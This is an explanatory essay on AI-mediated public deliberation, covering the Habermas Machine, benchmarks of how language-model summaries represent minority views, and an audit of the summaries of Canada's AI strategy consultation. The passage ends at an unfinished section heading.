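Participants write twice and vote on two sets of statements, all in private. Palomo Hernández objects that this prevents them from defending their views to each other. A driver who opposes the car charge might read in the group statement that night-shift workers have no bus, but could not ask one how she gets home.

The separation is deliberate and follows caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each side privately before proposing something that both might accept. Tessler and colleagues argue that people may be more honest when nobody is judging them and they can give their opinions anonymously. They concede that this kind of exchange largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy with support in principle may fail in practice if the people who have to carry it out do not trust each other.

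AI mediators can let people talk to each other directly. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), 711 people discussed controversial topics and could move between groups, while a language model suggested messages for them to send. People remained about as divided into like-minded groups as before when the suggestions reflected only the user's own position, but this division decreased when the model also considered other members' perspectives, although many people used few or none of the suggestions. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the Habermas Machine's procedure than to AI mediation in general.

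Sætra also criticizes the 2024 study for not measuring whether participants came to respect or trust each other. Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by citing surveys in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. But people can learn about a view without respecting the person who holds it, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether people need relationships of respect and trust to accept a policy over the long term.

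Early experiments on live conversations have had mixed results. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, found that AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did. The evidence that AI also helped people find better deals for both sides was only marginally significant. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three made decisions about charities, and people felt about equally heard and satisfied with or without an AI facilitator. Neither study shows that AI mediation builds trust between political opponents.

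### Agreement as the goal

Tessler and colleagues named the machine after Jürgen Habermas because, as they put it, he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Palomo Hernández thinks this misreads Habermas, who held that people should enter a discussion open to agreement but that the discussion can succeed without it. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether that agreement is morally inclusive.

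Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a shared account of a dispute. A statement might record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give people an agenda for their next discussion. They also describe the machine's outputs as proposals that participants can reject, not binding policies. This answers Palomo Hernández's claim that the machine treats its final statement as closed to further debate.

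But the procedure gives participants no easy way to reject every statement, because a ranked election always has a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the options. The agreement ratings would show this, so organizers could set a minimum rating and publish no statement when none reaches it. They could also include "we do not agree" among the options. Otherwise, a minister who sees only the winning text will not know whether the group supported it or just found it the least bad.

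To produce the questions, the researchers wrote 175 examples, had a language model generate 10,000 more from them, and removed unsuitable ones, which left about 5,500. Palomo Hernández objects that this left the political agenda to an AI and its designers, much as Bourdieu objected to pollsters' questions. He acknowledges that the machine doesn't require this, since participants could choose the questions themselves. However, participants in government consultations usually don't choose the questions.

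### Why group approval does not speak for a public

Suppose the transport ministry uses the machine with five residents, and all five approve a statement supporting the car charge. They can speak only for themselves, and the city's other 999,995 adults may not resemble them.

Random selection would not solve this for a group of five. If 40 percent of the city favors the charge and the rest oppose it, about 32 percent of randomly chosen groups of five would still start with a majority in favor. Most participants in the DeepMind experiments were volunteers from a paid research platform, which adds a selection problem.

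The assembly of 200 was a better sample, but its small groups each approved their own statements, so no single text had the approval of all 200. To include more people, Tessler and colleagues propose combining statements in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then look for agreement between tables. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make the process easier to check than one summary of a thousand opinions.

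This method could still leave out the views of small groups. If night-shift workers were 4 percent of the thousand, about two-thirds of randomly assigned tables would have none. Most of the remaining tables would have only one, who would have to persuade the table to mention the buses, and the point would then have to make it through two more rounds. The method would also take a lot of people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI speeds up the mediator's work but participants must still read, write and return. At 15 minutes per person, involving every adult in the city in a single question would take 250,000 hours.

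Even a large and representative group might behave differently if its statement decided policy. Participants in the experiments earned the same basic pay whatever their group concluded, and agreeing to a statement about taxes did not change anyone's taxes. If the statement would decide the car charge, a driver who could accept a low charge might claim to oppose any charge, to push the group toward a lower one. Campaign groups might coach their members on what to write. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere, and that nobody knows whether they would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real.

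The ministry could test a statement's wider support by asking a new random sample of residents whether they accept or reject it. Fish and colleagues did something similar when they had 100 new people rate their statements on abortion. Like a good poll, approval from such a sample would be evidence of support across the city, but only for that particular text.

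## Benchmark tests of how summaries treat minority views

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could give a low rank to a draft that ignored them. The 5,000 people who commented on the car charge cannot rank the ministry's summary, so someone else has to check whether it leaves people out. Researchers have built benchmarks that check this by running many models on the same material and scoring the results automatically. Benchmarks can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single summary, but their results depend on the scoring software.

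### How DeliberationBank scores a summary

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a benchmark called DeliberationBank. They collected 3,000 written opinions, 300 from US residents on each of ten questions. Five questions had two opposing sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

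Six new people judged each summary, for a total of 4,500 judgments. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. For representativeness, a 1 meant the summary ignored their view and a 4 meant it included most of their view. They also compared the summary with another one on the same question.

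Rating every summary from every participant's standpoint would take far too many people, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. The model takes the question, one person's opinion and a summary as input, and produces four scores from 0 to 1. The representativeness score measures how well the summary covers that person's opinion. One point on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on the model's scale, which has extra room at both ends for the comparisons between summaries.

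The researchers used the judge to test 18 models, most of them from 2025. Overall scores, which average the four measures, ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini, or about 3.4 to 4.0 on the five-point scale. Summary quality improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then leveled off. The researchers asked the models only for an overall summary and did not mention minority views, so the results reflect what models do by default.

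### Two definitions of a minority

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who said yes formed the self-described minority, and everyone who said no or was unsure formed the comparison group.

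Under the second definition, a minority view is one whose text is a statistical outlier, regardless of what its holder thinks of it. Software turned each opinion into an embedding and compared how isolated it was with how isolated its 20 nearest neighbors were. For tariffs, the software did this separately for people who expected a positive, negative or neutral effect, and the researchers counted the most isolated tenth of each group as outliers. For AI, the software sorted the opinions into eight topics, then looked for outliers within each.

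The two definitions mostly cover different people. Of the participants who met at least one definition, only 9.0 percent met both on tariffs and 9.6 percent on AI. Two unrelated groups, each with a tenth of the participants, would overlap by about 5 percent on this measure, so feeling unusual is at best a weak sign of having written something unusual. One person in the self-described minority was unsure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, much like many other participants. One outlier thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha.

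Neither definition quite matches the ordinary meaning of a minority view, which is a position that few participants hold. People can be wrong about how common their opinion is. The outlier test takes the same share of texts from each side of the tariff debate, so it doesn't show whether summaries underrepresent the smaller side. It would probably also miss the 200 night-shift workers in the car charge consultation. Their comments would resemble each other, so each comment's nearest neighbors would mostly come from other night-shift workers, and none would look isolated.

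Under both definitions, the summaries generally represented minorities less well:

| Question | Gap for self-described minority | Gap for outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Up to 0.08, depending on the model | 0.03 on average |
| AI in daily life | About 0.02 | 0.04 on average |

The researchers also randomly split the opinions into groups of the same relative sizes as the outliers and everyone else, and the gap between these groups was only 0.001 to 0.002. They then looked for outliers among the 300 opinions on each of the ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.0364, compared with 0.0011 for random splits.

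### How much the gaps matter

The largest gap, 0.08, is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and 0.0364 is less than a third of a point. An average gap of 0.0364 could mean that the summaries represented every outlier slightly less well, or that about one outlier in ten dropped from "mostly represented" to "not represented" while the rest were represented as well as everyone else. The second would be much worse for the people concerned, but the average doesn't distinguish between them.

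DeliberationJudge is also imprecise. Its scores correlate with human ratings at about 0.48, so they account for only about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. General-purpose models did worse, with the best reaching about 0.20, although GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness after seeing five examples. A ministry therefore could not rely on DeliberationJudge's scores to tell one night-shift worker whether the summary had covered her comment.

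Group averages are more reliable because random errors tend to cancel out. If the errors are independent, the average error across 100 opinions is typically about a tenth as large as the error on one. A correlation of 0.48 is therefore compatible with detecting a gap of 0.0364, and the results for random splits suggest that chance did not produce the gap.

The random splits cannot rule out an error that affects one group more than the other. The judge might give low scores to oddly worded or hesitant opinions even when the summary covers them, and a random split would hide this by spreading such opinions evenly between the two groups. This is a serious possibility because the gap for outliers was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from the weakest to the strongest. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a universal bias in summarization, but a biased judge would also produce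 similar gaps for very different models.

Researchers could write unusual opinions into summaries by hand and check whether the judge scores them as highly as common ones. They could also avoid the judge by finding the outliers among the 4,500 raters, who wrote opinions too, and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. Until someone runs such tests, the benchmark is good evidence that the judge's scores are lower for minorities, but weaker evidence that the summaries treat them worse.

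The judge is even less reliable on topics outside its training. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on questions about phones in schools and flexible working, its rank correlation with human ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. It would need new training data before anyone used it on the car charge. The benchmark's participants were also paid to answer researchers' questions, so the benchmark can't show whom a summary leaves out of a real consultation, such as Canada's on AI.

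### Who gets left out of parliamentary summaries

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested whether debate summaries treat each speaker fairly. The study used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries of these debates.

Standard measures of summary quality can fail to detect when a summary leaves out a speaker. Researchers invented a debate in which three people discuss spending money on doughnuts. BERTScore, a common measure that compares the meanings of words in two texts, gave 0.71 to a summary that left out one speaker but only 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase that included all three.

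The alternative method evaluates a summary one speaker at a time. A separate model reads only the summary and reconstructs what the speaker said, and BERTScore compares the reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary leaves a speaker out, the model has nothing to work from. In the doughnut example, this method scored the paraphrase at 0.56 and the summary that omitted a speaker at 0.51. Three people checked reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent of them accurate and complete.

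The method also measures omission and misrepresentation separately. It checks how much of a speech the summary includes, and how much of what it attributes to the speaker is supported by the speech. A summary could score well on the second measure by saying almost nothing about the speaker.

When people spoke had the largest effect. The two Claude models represented early speakers best, while two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favored late speakers and often left out those in the middle. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. The importance of the speeches can't fully explain this pattern, because different models favored opposite ends of the same debates. It may explain part of it, since speaking order isn't random and opening speakers may say more that belongs in a summary.

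Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly reduce the effect. Splitting the work into stages helped more. A model first summarized each speech under fixed headings, including the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then combined the positions into one summary, the arguments into another, and so on, before writing the final text.

In the study's regression for Claude Sonnet 4, when the model summarized the whole debate at once, the expected score was about 0.46 for someone who spoke at the very start and 0.17 for someone in the middle. With the staged method, the scores were about 0.38 and 0.26, so speakers in the middle gained but the first speakers lost. The intermediate summaries by theme seem to matter, because a simpler version that went straight from the individual speeches to the final text deepened the dip in scores for middle speakers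 with Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

The staged method did not fix two other disparities. The models represented speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles less faithfully, even when working from official English translations. The researchers used the number of articles as a rough guide to how much training data the models had in each language. Some of this gap may come from the measurement, because the scoring software had to compare English text with the original speeches and may work less well in those languages.

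The Claude models' summaries also favored parties to the left of center, mainly by including more of what their members said. Phi-4 showed the same tendency, but only after the staged method had reduced the effect of speaking order. Before that, the model left out so many people that the researchers couldn't measure any difference between parties.

In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) have since turned to analyzing the arguments in a debate. This might avoid a weakness of similarity scores, which do not reliably distinguish support from opposition.

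### Why rare views get lost

The simplest explanation for why summaries omit minority views is that few people express them. A short summary of 1,000 opinions has room for only a few points, and a point that one person makes competes for space with others that hundreds of people make. Leaving it out is often right, since a minister doesn't need to know about every trivial comment. But frequency is a poor guide to importance when a single comment reports a danger that nobody else has noticed. Quotas for representation don't ensure that such a comment is included either.

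Rare views can disappear even earlier if the operator gives the model only a sample. If ten of 5,000 people raise a concern and the model reads 100 comments at random, it has about an 82 percent chance of missing all ten. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) partly addresses this problem by sorting opinions by topic, sentiment and emotion, then drawing a sample that is balanced across these categories. On product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts, this method covered more topics than random sampling. It would help the night-shift workers only if the software recognized night buses as a separate topic.

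Hedged wording may also play a part. Zhu and colleagues suggest that self-described minorities write with less confidence, which makes their views easier to overlook. They base this on reading examples and did not test it. Research on other kinds of text makes it plausible that models handle uncertainty badly. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended to make tentative scientific and medical statements sound more certain when rewriting them. Better instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt more than formal ones.

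Members of the public are more likely than officials to write conversationally. A resident might write, "I'm not sure, but maybe this isn't fair on people who work nights," and the summary might say that opponents consider the charge unfair. This summary includes the resident's view but omits the doubt, and a coverage score might not reflect the change. Repeated rewriting could make this worse. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, shifts in certainty accumulated over successive rewrites of medical text, though not of scientific text. The staged method that helped speakers in the middle of a debate also rewrites their words several times.

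The evidence on comment order is more mixed than the parliamentary study alone suggests. The abstract of the DeliberationBank paper warns that models are sensitive to the order of opinions, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats the warning. But in the latest version of the DeliberationBank paper, Zhu and colleagues found no meaningful effect when they gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments. Scores did not consistently rise or fall with a comment's place in the list.

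The two studies may not conflict. A debate consists of long speeches by named people, so a summary that skips one speech leaves out that speaker's views. Comments in a consultation are short and often repeat each other, so a model that neglects the middle of the list may still pick up the same points near the beginning or end. But it could miss a point that appears only once, in the middle. An average across all comments could therefore show no order effect even if position affected whether the rarest points were included. Summarizing the comments several times, reshuffling them each time, would be an easy way to check.

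Another explanation is that models produce fluent, coherent text even when the opinions they summarize conflict. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that models often resolve the conflict while writing, so the summary suggests a consensus that doesn't exist.

They tested this on film reviews. In one method, a model merged all of a film's reviews directly into a summary. In another, software first extracted each critic's opinion of seven aspects of the film, such as the plot and the performances, and combined them mathematically into an overall profile. The model only had to put this profile into words. GPT-4.1 scored how well the summaries preserved disagreement between critics, from 1 to 10:

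| Model writing the summary | Merging reviews directly | Combining opinions first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Combining the opinions first helped the weak models but made GPT-5 worse on this measure. Aghaebe and colleagues also read summaries for 50 films and found that GPT-5 was the most systematic at distinguishing majority from minority opinions when it merged reviews directly. A strong model can apparently handle open disagreement if instructed to.

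The fixed list of aspects is a drawback for public consultations. It suits film reviews because every film has a plot and performances, but a ministry consulting on a car charge might not think to list night buses. A system that counts opinions only on listed topics would then measure the division over cost accurately but leave out the concern about night buses.

Methods for checking whether a summary is balanced can also be unreliable. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) examined a summary of 75 real comments on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. The summary looked unbalanced when compared with hand-assigned labels. Two auditing methods reflected this imbalance. A third made the summary look nearly fair overall, though it identified some of the neglected comments individually. All three used embeddings to guess which comments each person would approve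 of.

### What newer models might change

Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, is the newest model in the DeliberationBank and parliamentary studies. More recent benchmarks mostly test related abilities. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two, Overton-Bench and PluralEval, which measure the range of opinions in models' own answers. A model could do well on these by knowing what people tend to think about a topic and still leave a resident's unexpected comment out of a summary.

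*DOCKET* (2026) comes closer to public consultation. It uses 42.3 million comments on proposed US federal rules to compare models' suggestions for changing a rule with what real commenters said. The models mostly made the same points as government and industry commenters, and rarely those of labor unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person did not help. The study tests drafting comments, not summarizing them, but it suggests which arguments models produce most readily. If summaries show the same tendency, an individual's unusual complaint would be at a disadvantage against a trade association's standard one.

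The older results are mixed on whether better models will solve the problem. GPT-5 was the least affected by speaking order and handled conflicting film reviews well, so those weaknesses may fade as models improve. But the gap for outliers in DeliberationBank was nearly the same for the weakest and strongest models. If the gap is real, newer models may well have it too, and if it comes from the judge, rerunning the benchmark would reproduce the error.

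A rerun would be more informative if researchers knew how many comments raised a particular point. They could add 5, 50 or 200 comments about night buses to several thousand others, vary their wording and position, and count how often each model's summary mentioned the buses. People could check the results by reading the summaries, without a trained judge. The ministry could run the same test on its own software before the consultation opened.

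## An audit of the summaries of Canada's AI consultation

Benchmarks mostly use material that researchers gathered for the test. Canada's government published its summaries of a real consultation along with the original comments, which made it possible to check the summaries against what people wrote. The consultation was about AI policy, and language models processed comments from some people who had written in to object to AI.

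Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible, accepted comments online from October 1 to 31, 2025. In total, 11,383 people submitted over 64,600 responses to 26 questions, making this the largest consultation in the department's history. A task force of 28 experts also submitted 32 reports. ISED published its summary of the input, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), on February 2, 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

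Four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sorted the responses into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages, and ISED reports that the system put at least 90 percent of responses into the right category. At that rate, up to about 6,460 of the 64,600 responses could be in the wrong category. The report paraphrases some of the system's output and copies some of it directly. Outside experts suggested using the task force's reports to help find "meaningful minority opinions", but ISED does not say what this search found.

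The respondents were not a representative sample of Canadians. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, argues that the one-month deadline favored people with time and resources. She also describes a group of civil society organizations and individuals that announced a boycott and set up its own consultation. If strong critics of AI stayed away, they are underrepresented in the comments, and an audit based on the comments cannot detect this.

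### What the audit compared

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Sachit Mahajan (2026) examined the summaries for two of the consultation's eight topics. Participatory provenance is Mahajan's term for tracing how individual submissions change or disappear on the way to an official summary. The audit used the published comments but not the classifications ISED's own system had given them.

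One six-sentence summary covers education and skills. It calls for digital literacy for everyone, advanced training for specialists, and AI lessons in schools and colleges. It puts critical thinking above narrow technical training, and ends with concerns about job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency". The other, also six sentences long, covers safe AI and public trust. It calls for transparency, certification, independent audits and public education. It also lists risks such as bias and privacy breaches, and ends by noting that many respondents expressed "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demanded strict regulation.

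After removing very short, duplicate, off-topic and French-language responses, Mahajan had 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. Mahajan adds these up to 5,253 respondents, but 2,392 people answered on both topics, so the audit covers 2,861 people, or about a quarter of those who took part. The audit cannot show how the summaries treated people who wrote in French.

### How a coverage score works

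Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic, up to three of them, into a single text and used software to turn it into an embedding. Each summary sentence got an embedding too. A person's coverage score is the similarity between their text and whichever summary sentence is closest to it:

c(i) = max over j of cos(e_i, s_j)

Here e_i is the embedding of person i's text and s_j is the embedding of sentence j. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Every embedding in this audit has a length of 1, so calculating the cosine similarity takes only multiplication and addition.

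The real embeddings had 3,072 numbers each, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a night-shift worker's comment on the car charge has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the ministry's summary has three sentences:

| Summary sentence | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters expect cleaner air | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |
| Opponents object to the cost | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
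| Night-shift workers have no bus | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |

The worker's coverage is 0.96, the highest of the three. If the ministry deleted the sentence about buses, her score would fall only to 0.80, because her comment also resembles the sentence about cost. A high score therefore does not guarantee that the summary includes someone's point. The score can also fall when the summary includes the point in more general terms. Mahajan gives the example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement".

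### Why about one person in six counted as excluded

Mahajan counted people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average for their topic. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around the average. By this rule, the education summary excluded 421 people, or 16.9 percent, and the trust summary excluded 422, or 15.3 percent.

These percentages are almost useless for judging the quality of the summaries, because a very bad summary could produce the same percentage as a good one. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16 percent of scores are more than one standard deviation below the average. If ISED had published a better education summary that raised everyone's coverage by 0.1, the average and the cut-off would have risen by the same amount, and the same 421 people would still have counted as excluded.

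Moving the cut-off gives similar results. At half a standard deviation below the average, the education summary excluded 31.8 percent of people, compared with 31 percent for a bell curve. At two standard deviations below, it excluded 1.6 percent, compared with about 2 percent. The trust summary, however, excluded 4.6 percent at two standard deviations, or about 127 people. This is twice the number expected from a bell curve and suggests that an unusually large group was far from every sentence in the summary.

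The cut-off is still useful for comparing groups. If the summaries treated everyone alike, about 16 percent of each group would fall below it, but the share was far higher in some groups.

### Six random participants as a summary

To judge the summaries as a whole, Mahajan compared them with a random-participant baseline. For each topic, Mahajan picked six participants at random, treated their texts as the six sentences of a summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage, repeating this 2,000 times.

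| Topic | Average coverage, official summary | Average coverage, random participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 0.514 | 0.565 | −9.1% |
| Safe AI and public trust | 0.533 | 0.579 | −8.0% |

Six people chosen at random could represent the public better than the official report, which looks like a serious failure. Mahajan accepts that six random comments would not make a usable policy document, but thinks a good summary should score higher than they do.

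However, the random texts have advantages unrelated to whose views they represent. They are raw comments, so they may resemble other raw comments in style, with informal phrasing and first-person answers. Each can also contain one person's answers to three questions and is compared with other people's answers to the same questions, while a summary sentence usually makes only one or two points. Even a perfectly fair set of six policy sentences might therefore score lower than the random texts.

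Rewriting the official summary in the style of the comments, or the random comments in the style of a government report, would help separate style from substance. The audit's methods include a version of the first check, in which a language model paraphrases the official summary before the software scores it again. But the audit reports figures only for the other baselines.

The evidence that the summaries did worse than chance is also weaker than the paper suggests. Mahajan reports a p-value below 0.001, meaning fewer than one random draw in 1,000 should score as low as the official summary. But both summaries scored only about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random scores followed a bell curve, 17 or 18 draws in 1,000 would score that low. The result is still unlikely to be luck, but it may show only that official prose doesn't sound like public comments.

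### Distances and key phrases

A person's coverage depends on only one summary sentence, so Mahajan also compared the whole set of comments with the whole summary, using the Wasserstein-2 distance. It measures how far the comments would have to move, at minimum, to match the six summary sentences. The distance was 0.706 for the education summary, compared with an average of 0.671 for random participants, and 0.684 for the trust summary, compared with 0.665. The trust summary's distance is only about 0.8 standard deviations above the random average, and about one random draw in five would do worse.

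This distance is also an odd test of fairness because it could give a summary a worse score for mentioning a minority. It weights every sentence equally, so each of the ministry's six sentences has to account for exactly one-sixth of the participants. If the ministry gave one sentence to the night-shift workers, who were 4 percent of respondents, the calculation would have to assign that sentence to many people who wrote about something else.

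The third measure compares key phrases in the summaries and the comments. Software extracted 30 phrases from each summary and over 2,200 from the comments on each topic, then looked for matches. Precision is the share of the summary's phrases that also appear in the comments. Recall is the share of the comments' phrases that appear in the summary.

| Topic | Phrases in summary | Phrases in comments | Precision | Recall |
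|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 30 | 2,272 | 76.7% | 13.2% |
| Safe AI and public trust | 30 | 2,265 | 83.3% | 18.2% |

Mahajan calls this pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression" and argues that a fair process would produce roughly equal precision and recall. But an honest summary this short should have high precision and low recall, because six sentences have no room for 2,272 phrases. If each of the summary's 30 phrases matched exactly one phrase from the comments, precision would be 100 percent and recall 1.3 percent. The actual recall is higher because one summary phrase can match many similar phrases in the comments. A dishonest summary could also have high precision and low recall.

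A closer look at 20 matched phrases per topic is more informative. GPT-4o-mini judged that the summaries kept the meaning and force of 15 phrases on each topic. It judged that they softened five on education and four on trust, mainly phrases about urgency, opposition and risk. Mahajan ran the model five times to check that its answers were consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The samples are also small.

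The model also labeled one sentence about education as a reversal of what participants wanted. The summary puts critical thinking above narrow technical training, whereas participants in the closest comments wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace AI training. This looks more like softening, since both favor critical thinking.

### Which views scored worst

The audit's most important finding concerns whose comments scored poorly. Software sorted the participants into clusters with similar embeddings, nine for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini then named each cluster after reading the ten texts closest to its center. These are some of the best- and worst-covered clusters:

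| Topic | Cluster | People | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic Education and Community Engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.0% |
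| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through Transparency and Regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan calls the pattern "unambiguous" and says that exclusion is concentrated among people who criticized, opposed or distrusted AI. Several clusters do not fit this pattern. Only two of the 304 people skeptical of AI in education fell below the cut-off. Another cluster, "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness", had 415 members. Mahajan's main results do not include its exclusion rate, but the published figures for the other clusters imply that at most ten of its members were excluded.

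The cluster on transparency and regulation is harder to explain. The audit counted half of its members as excluded, although the trust summary opens with transparency and ends with strict regulation. The cluster's name may describe its comments poorly, or the coverage score can be low for people whose main demands are in the summary. Either possibility makes the 88.1 percent figure less certain.

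Even so, people in clusters whose names suggest criticism of AI were about four times as likely as everyone else to have low coverage. This group includes the two skeptical clusters that scored well. On education, 34 percent of these 864 people fell below the cut-off, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. On trust, the figures were about 30 percent of 929 people and 8 percent of everyone else.

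Some of this could come from how critics write. People whose responses were in the shortest fifth scored almost 0.04 lower than others, or about a third of a standard deviation, after adjustment for other features of their text. Forceful and hedged wording were both associated with slightly higher coverage. The result for hedged wording doesn't support the suggestion from benchmark research that summarizers overlook hesitant opinions more easily. Mahajan warns that unmeasured traits such as education could affect both how people write and how well a summary covers them.

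People who scored poorly on one topic also tended to score poorly on the other. Of the 2,392 who answered on both topics, 154 fell below both cut-offs, while about 54 would be expected to by chance. Mahajan infers that exclusion depends partly on the person. But someone who rejects AI in schools will probably reject it elsewhere, so this overlap could reflect opinions as much as writing style.

Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, and the same clusters scored badly. The results for individuals were less consistent. The models put 86 to 91 percent of people on the same side of the cut-off, but most people were above it under every model. If each model excluded about 16 percent of people, a second model would have included between a quarter and two-fifths of those the first excluded. The scores are therefore too unreliable to show that the government ignored a particular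 citizen.

### What a reader can check

The summaries themselves are the best support for the audit's finding. According to Mahajan, comments in the education cluster with the worst coverage raised concerns about data exploitation, corporate capture of educational technology, and the displacement of traditional teaching. None of these concerns appears in the six sentences, which also don't mention that some respondents opposed AI in general.

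The rules for proportional representation can be used to judge whether the six-sentence summary should have included this opposition. With 2,496 people and six sentences, a group needs 416 members to be entitled to a sentence. The education-technology critics are too few on their own, but together with the cluster opposed to AI in society they number 560. If one sentence would have satisfied most of them, they were entitled to it. On trust, the clusters that distrusted oversight or rejected AI had 514 members, above the quota of 460, and the summary's closing sentence about skepticism partly represents them.

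That sentence may not satisfy the people who distrusted oversight. Mahajan reports that they questioned whether technology companies could be held accountable at all. The summary turns their distrust into a demand for strict regulation and penalties, which someone would make if they thought accountability could work.

The consultation's questions may have contributed to the problem. ISED asked how Canada could build public trust in AI and ensure equal access to AI literacy. Someone who thinks people are right to distrust AI cannot directly answer the first question. Bourdieu made the same complaint about pollsters' questions. A summary organized around the government's questions will tend to keep the proposals and omit objections to the questions.

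Mahajan has also released software, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, that lets officials upload comments and a draft summary, see which clusters have low coverage, and revise the draft. It would work well for choosing which comments to read, but treating its scores as a target would be risky, because officials could raise them by copying the comments' style without adding any neglected views. In this consultation, the worst-covered clusters, one per topic, contained about 306 excluded responses in total. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 26 hours and judge whether the summaries had left out anything important.

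### Whether AI caused the loss

Mahajan attributes the gaps to "a structural property of neural summarization". The audit cannot establish this because it did not include a summary written by people. A civil servant limited to six sentences might have left out the same critics. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023), an earlier study of reviews, social media posts and transcripts, found that summaries written by people and by language models both represented different groups' perspectives poorly.

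People also helped produce the official text, so views could have disappeared when the models sorted the comments, when they summarized the themes, or when officials edited the result. ISED has not published the intermediate drafts that would show where any views were lost. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost points out in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the department also did not disclose its instructions to the models, its classification criteria, or how its reviewers checked the output.

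A rougher test suggests that language models can preserve disagreement when asked. ISED had used the same method on the 32 expert reports, so the law professor Michael Geist gave them to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement (*An Illusion of Consensus*, 2026). Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian firms. Geist found that this dispute was largely missing from the official summary, which presented trust as a goal everyone shared.

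Geist's test covers the experts' reports, not the public's comments, and he asked specifically about disagreement, which ISED may not have done. But if other models could find the dispute in the same documents, summarizing with AI does not inevitably hide it. The government's instructions or editing are at least as plausible a cause. Scassa adds that people put their own spin on summaries all the time, and that describing a technical process can make the result seem more objective than it is.

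### From "strong skepticism" to what Canadians wanted

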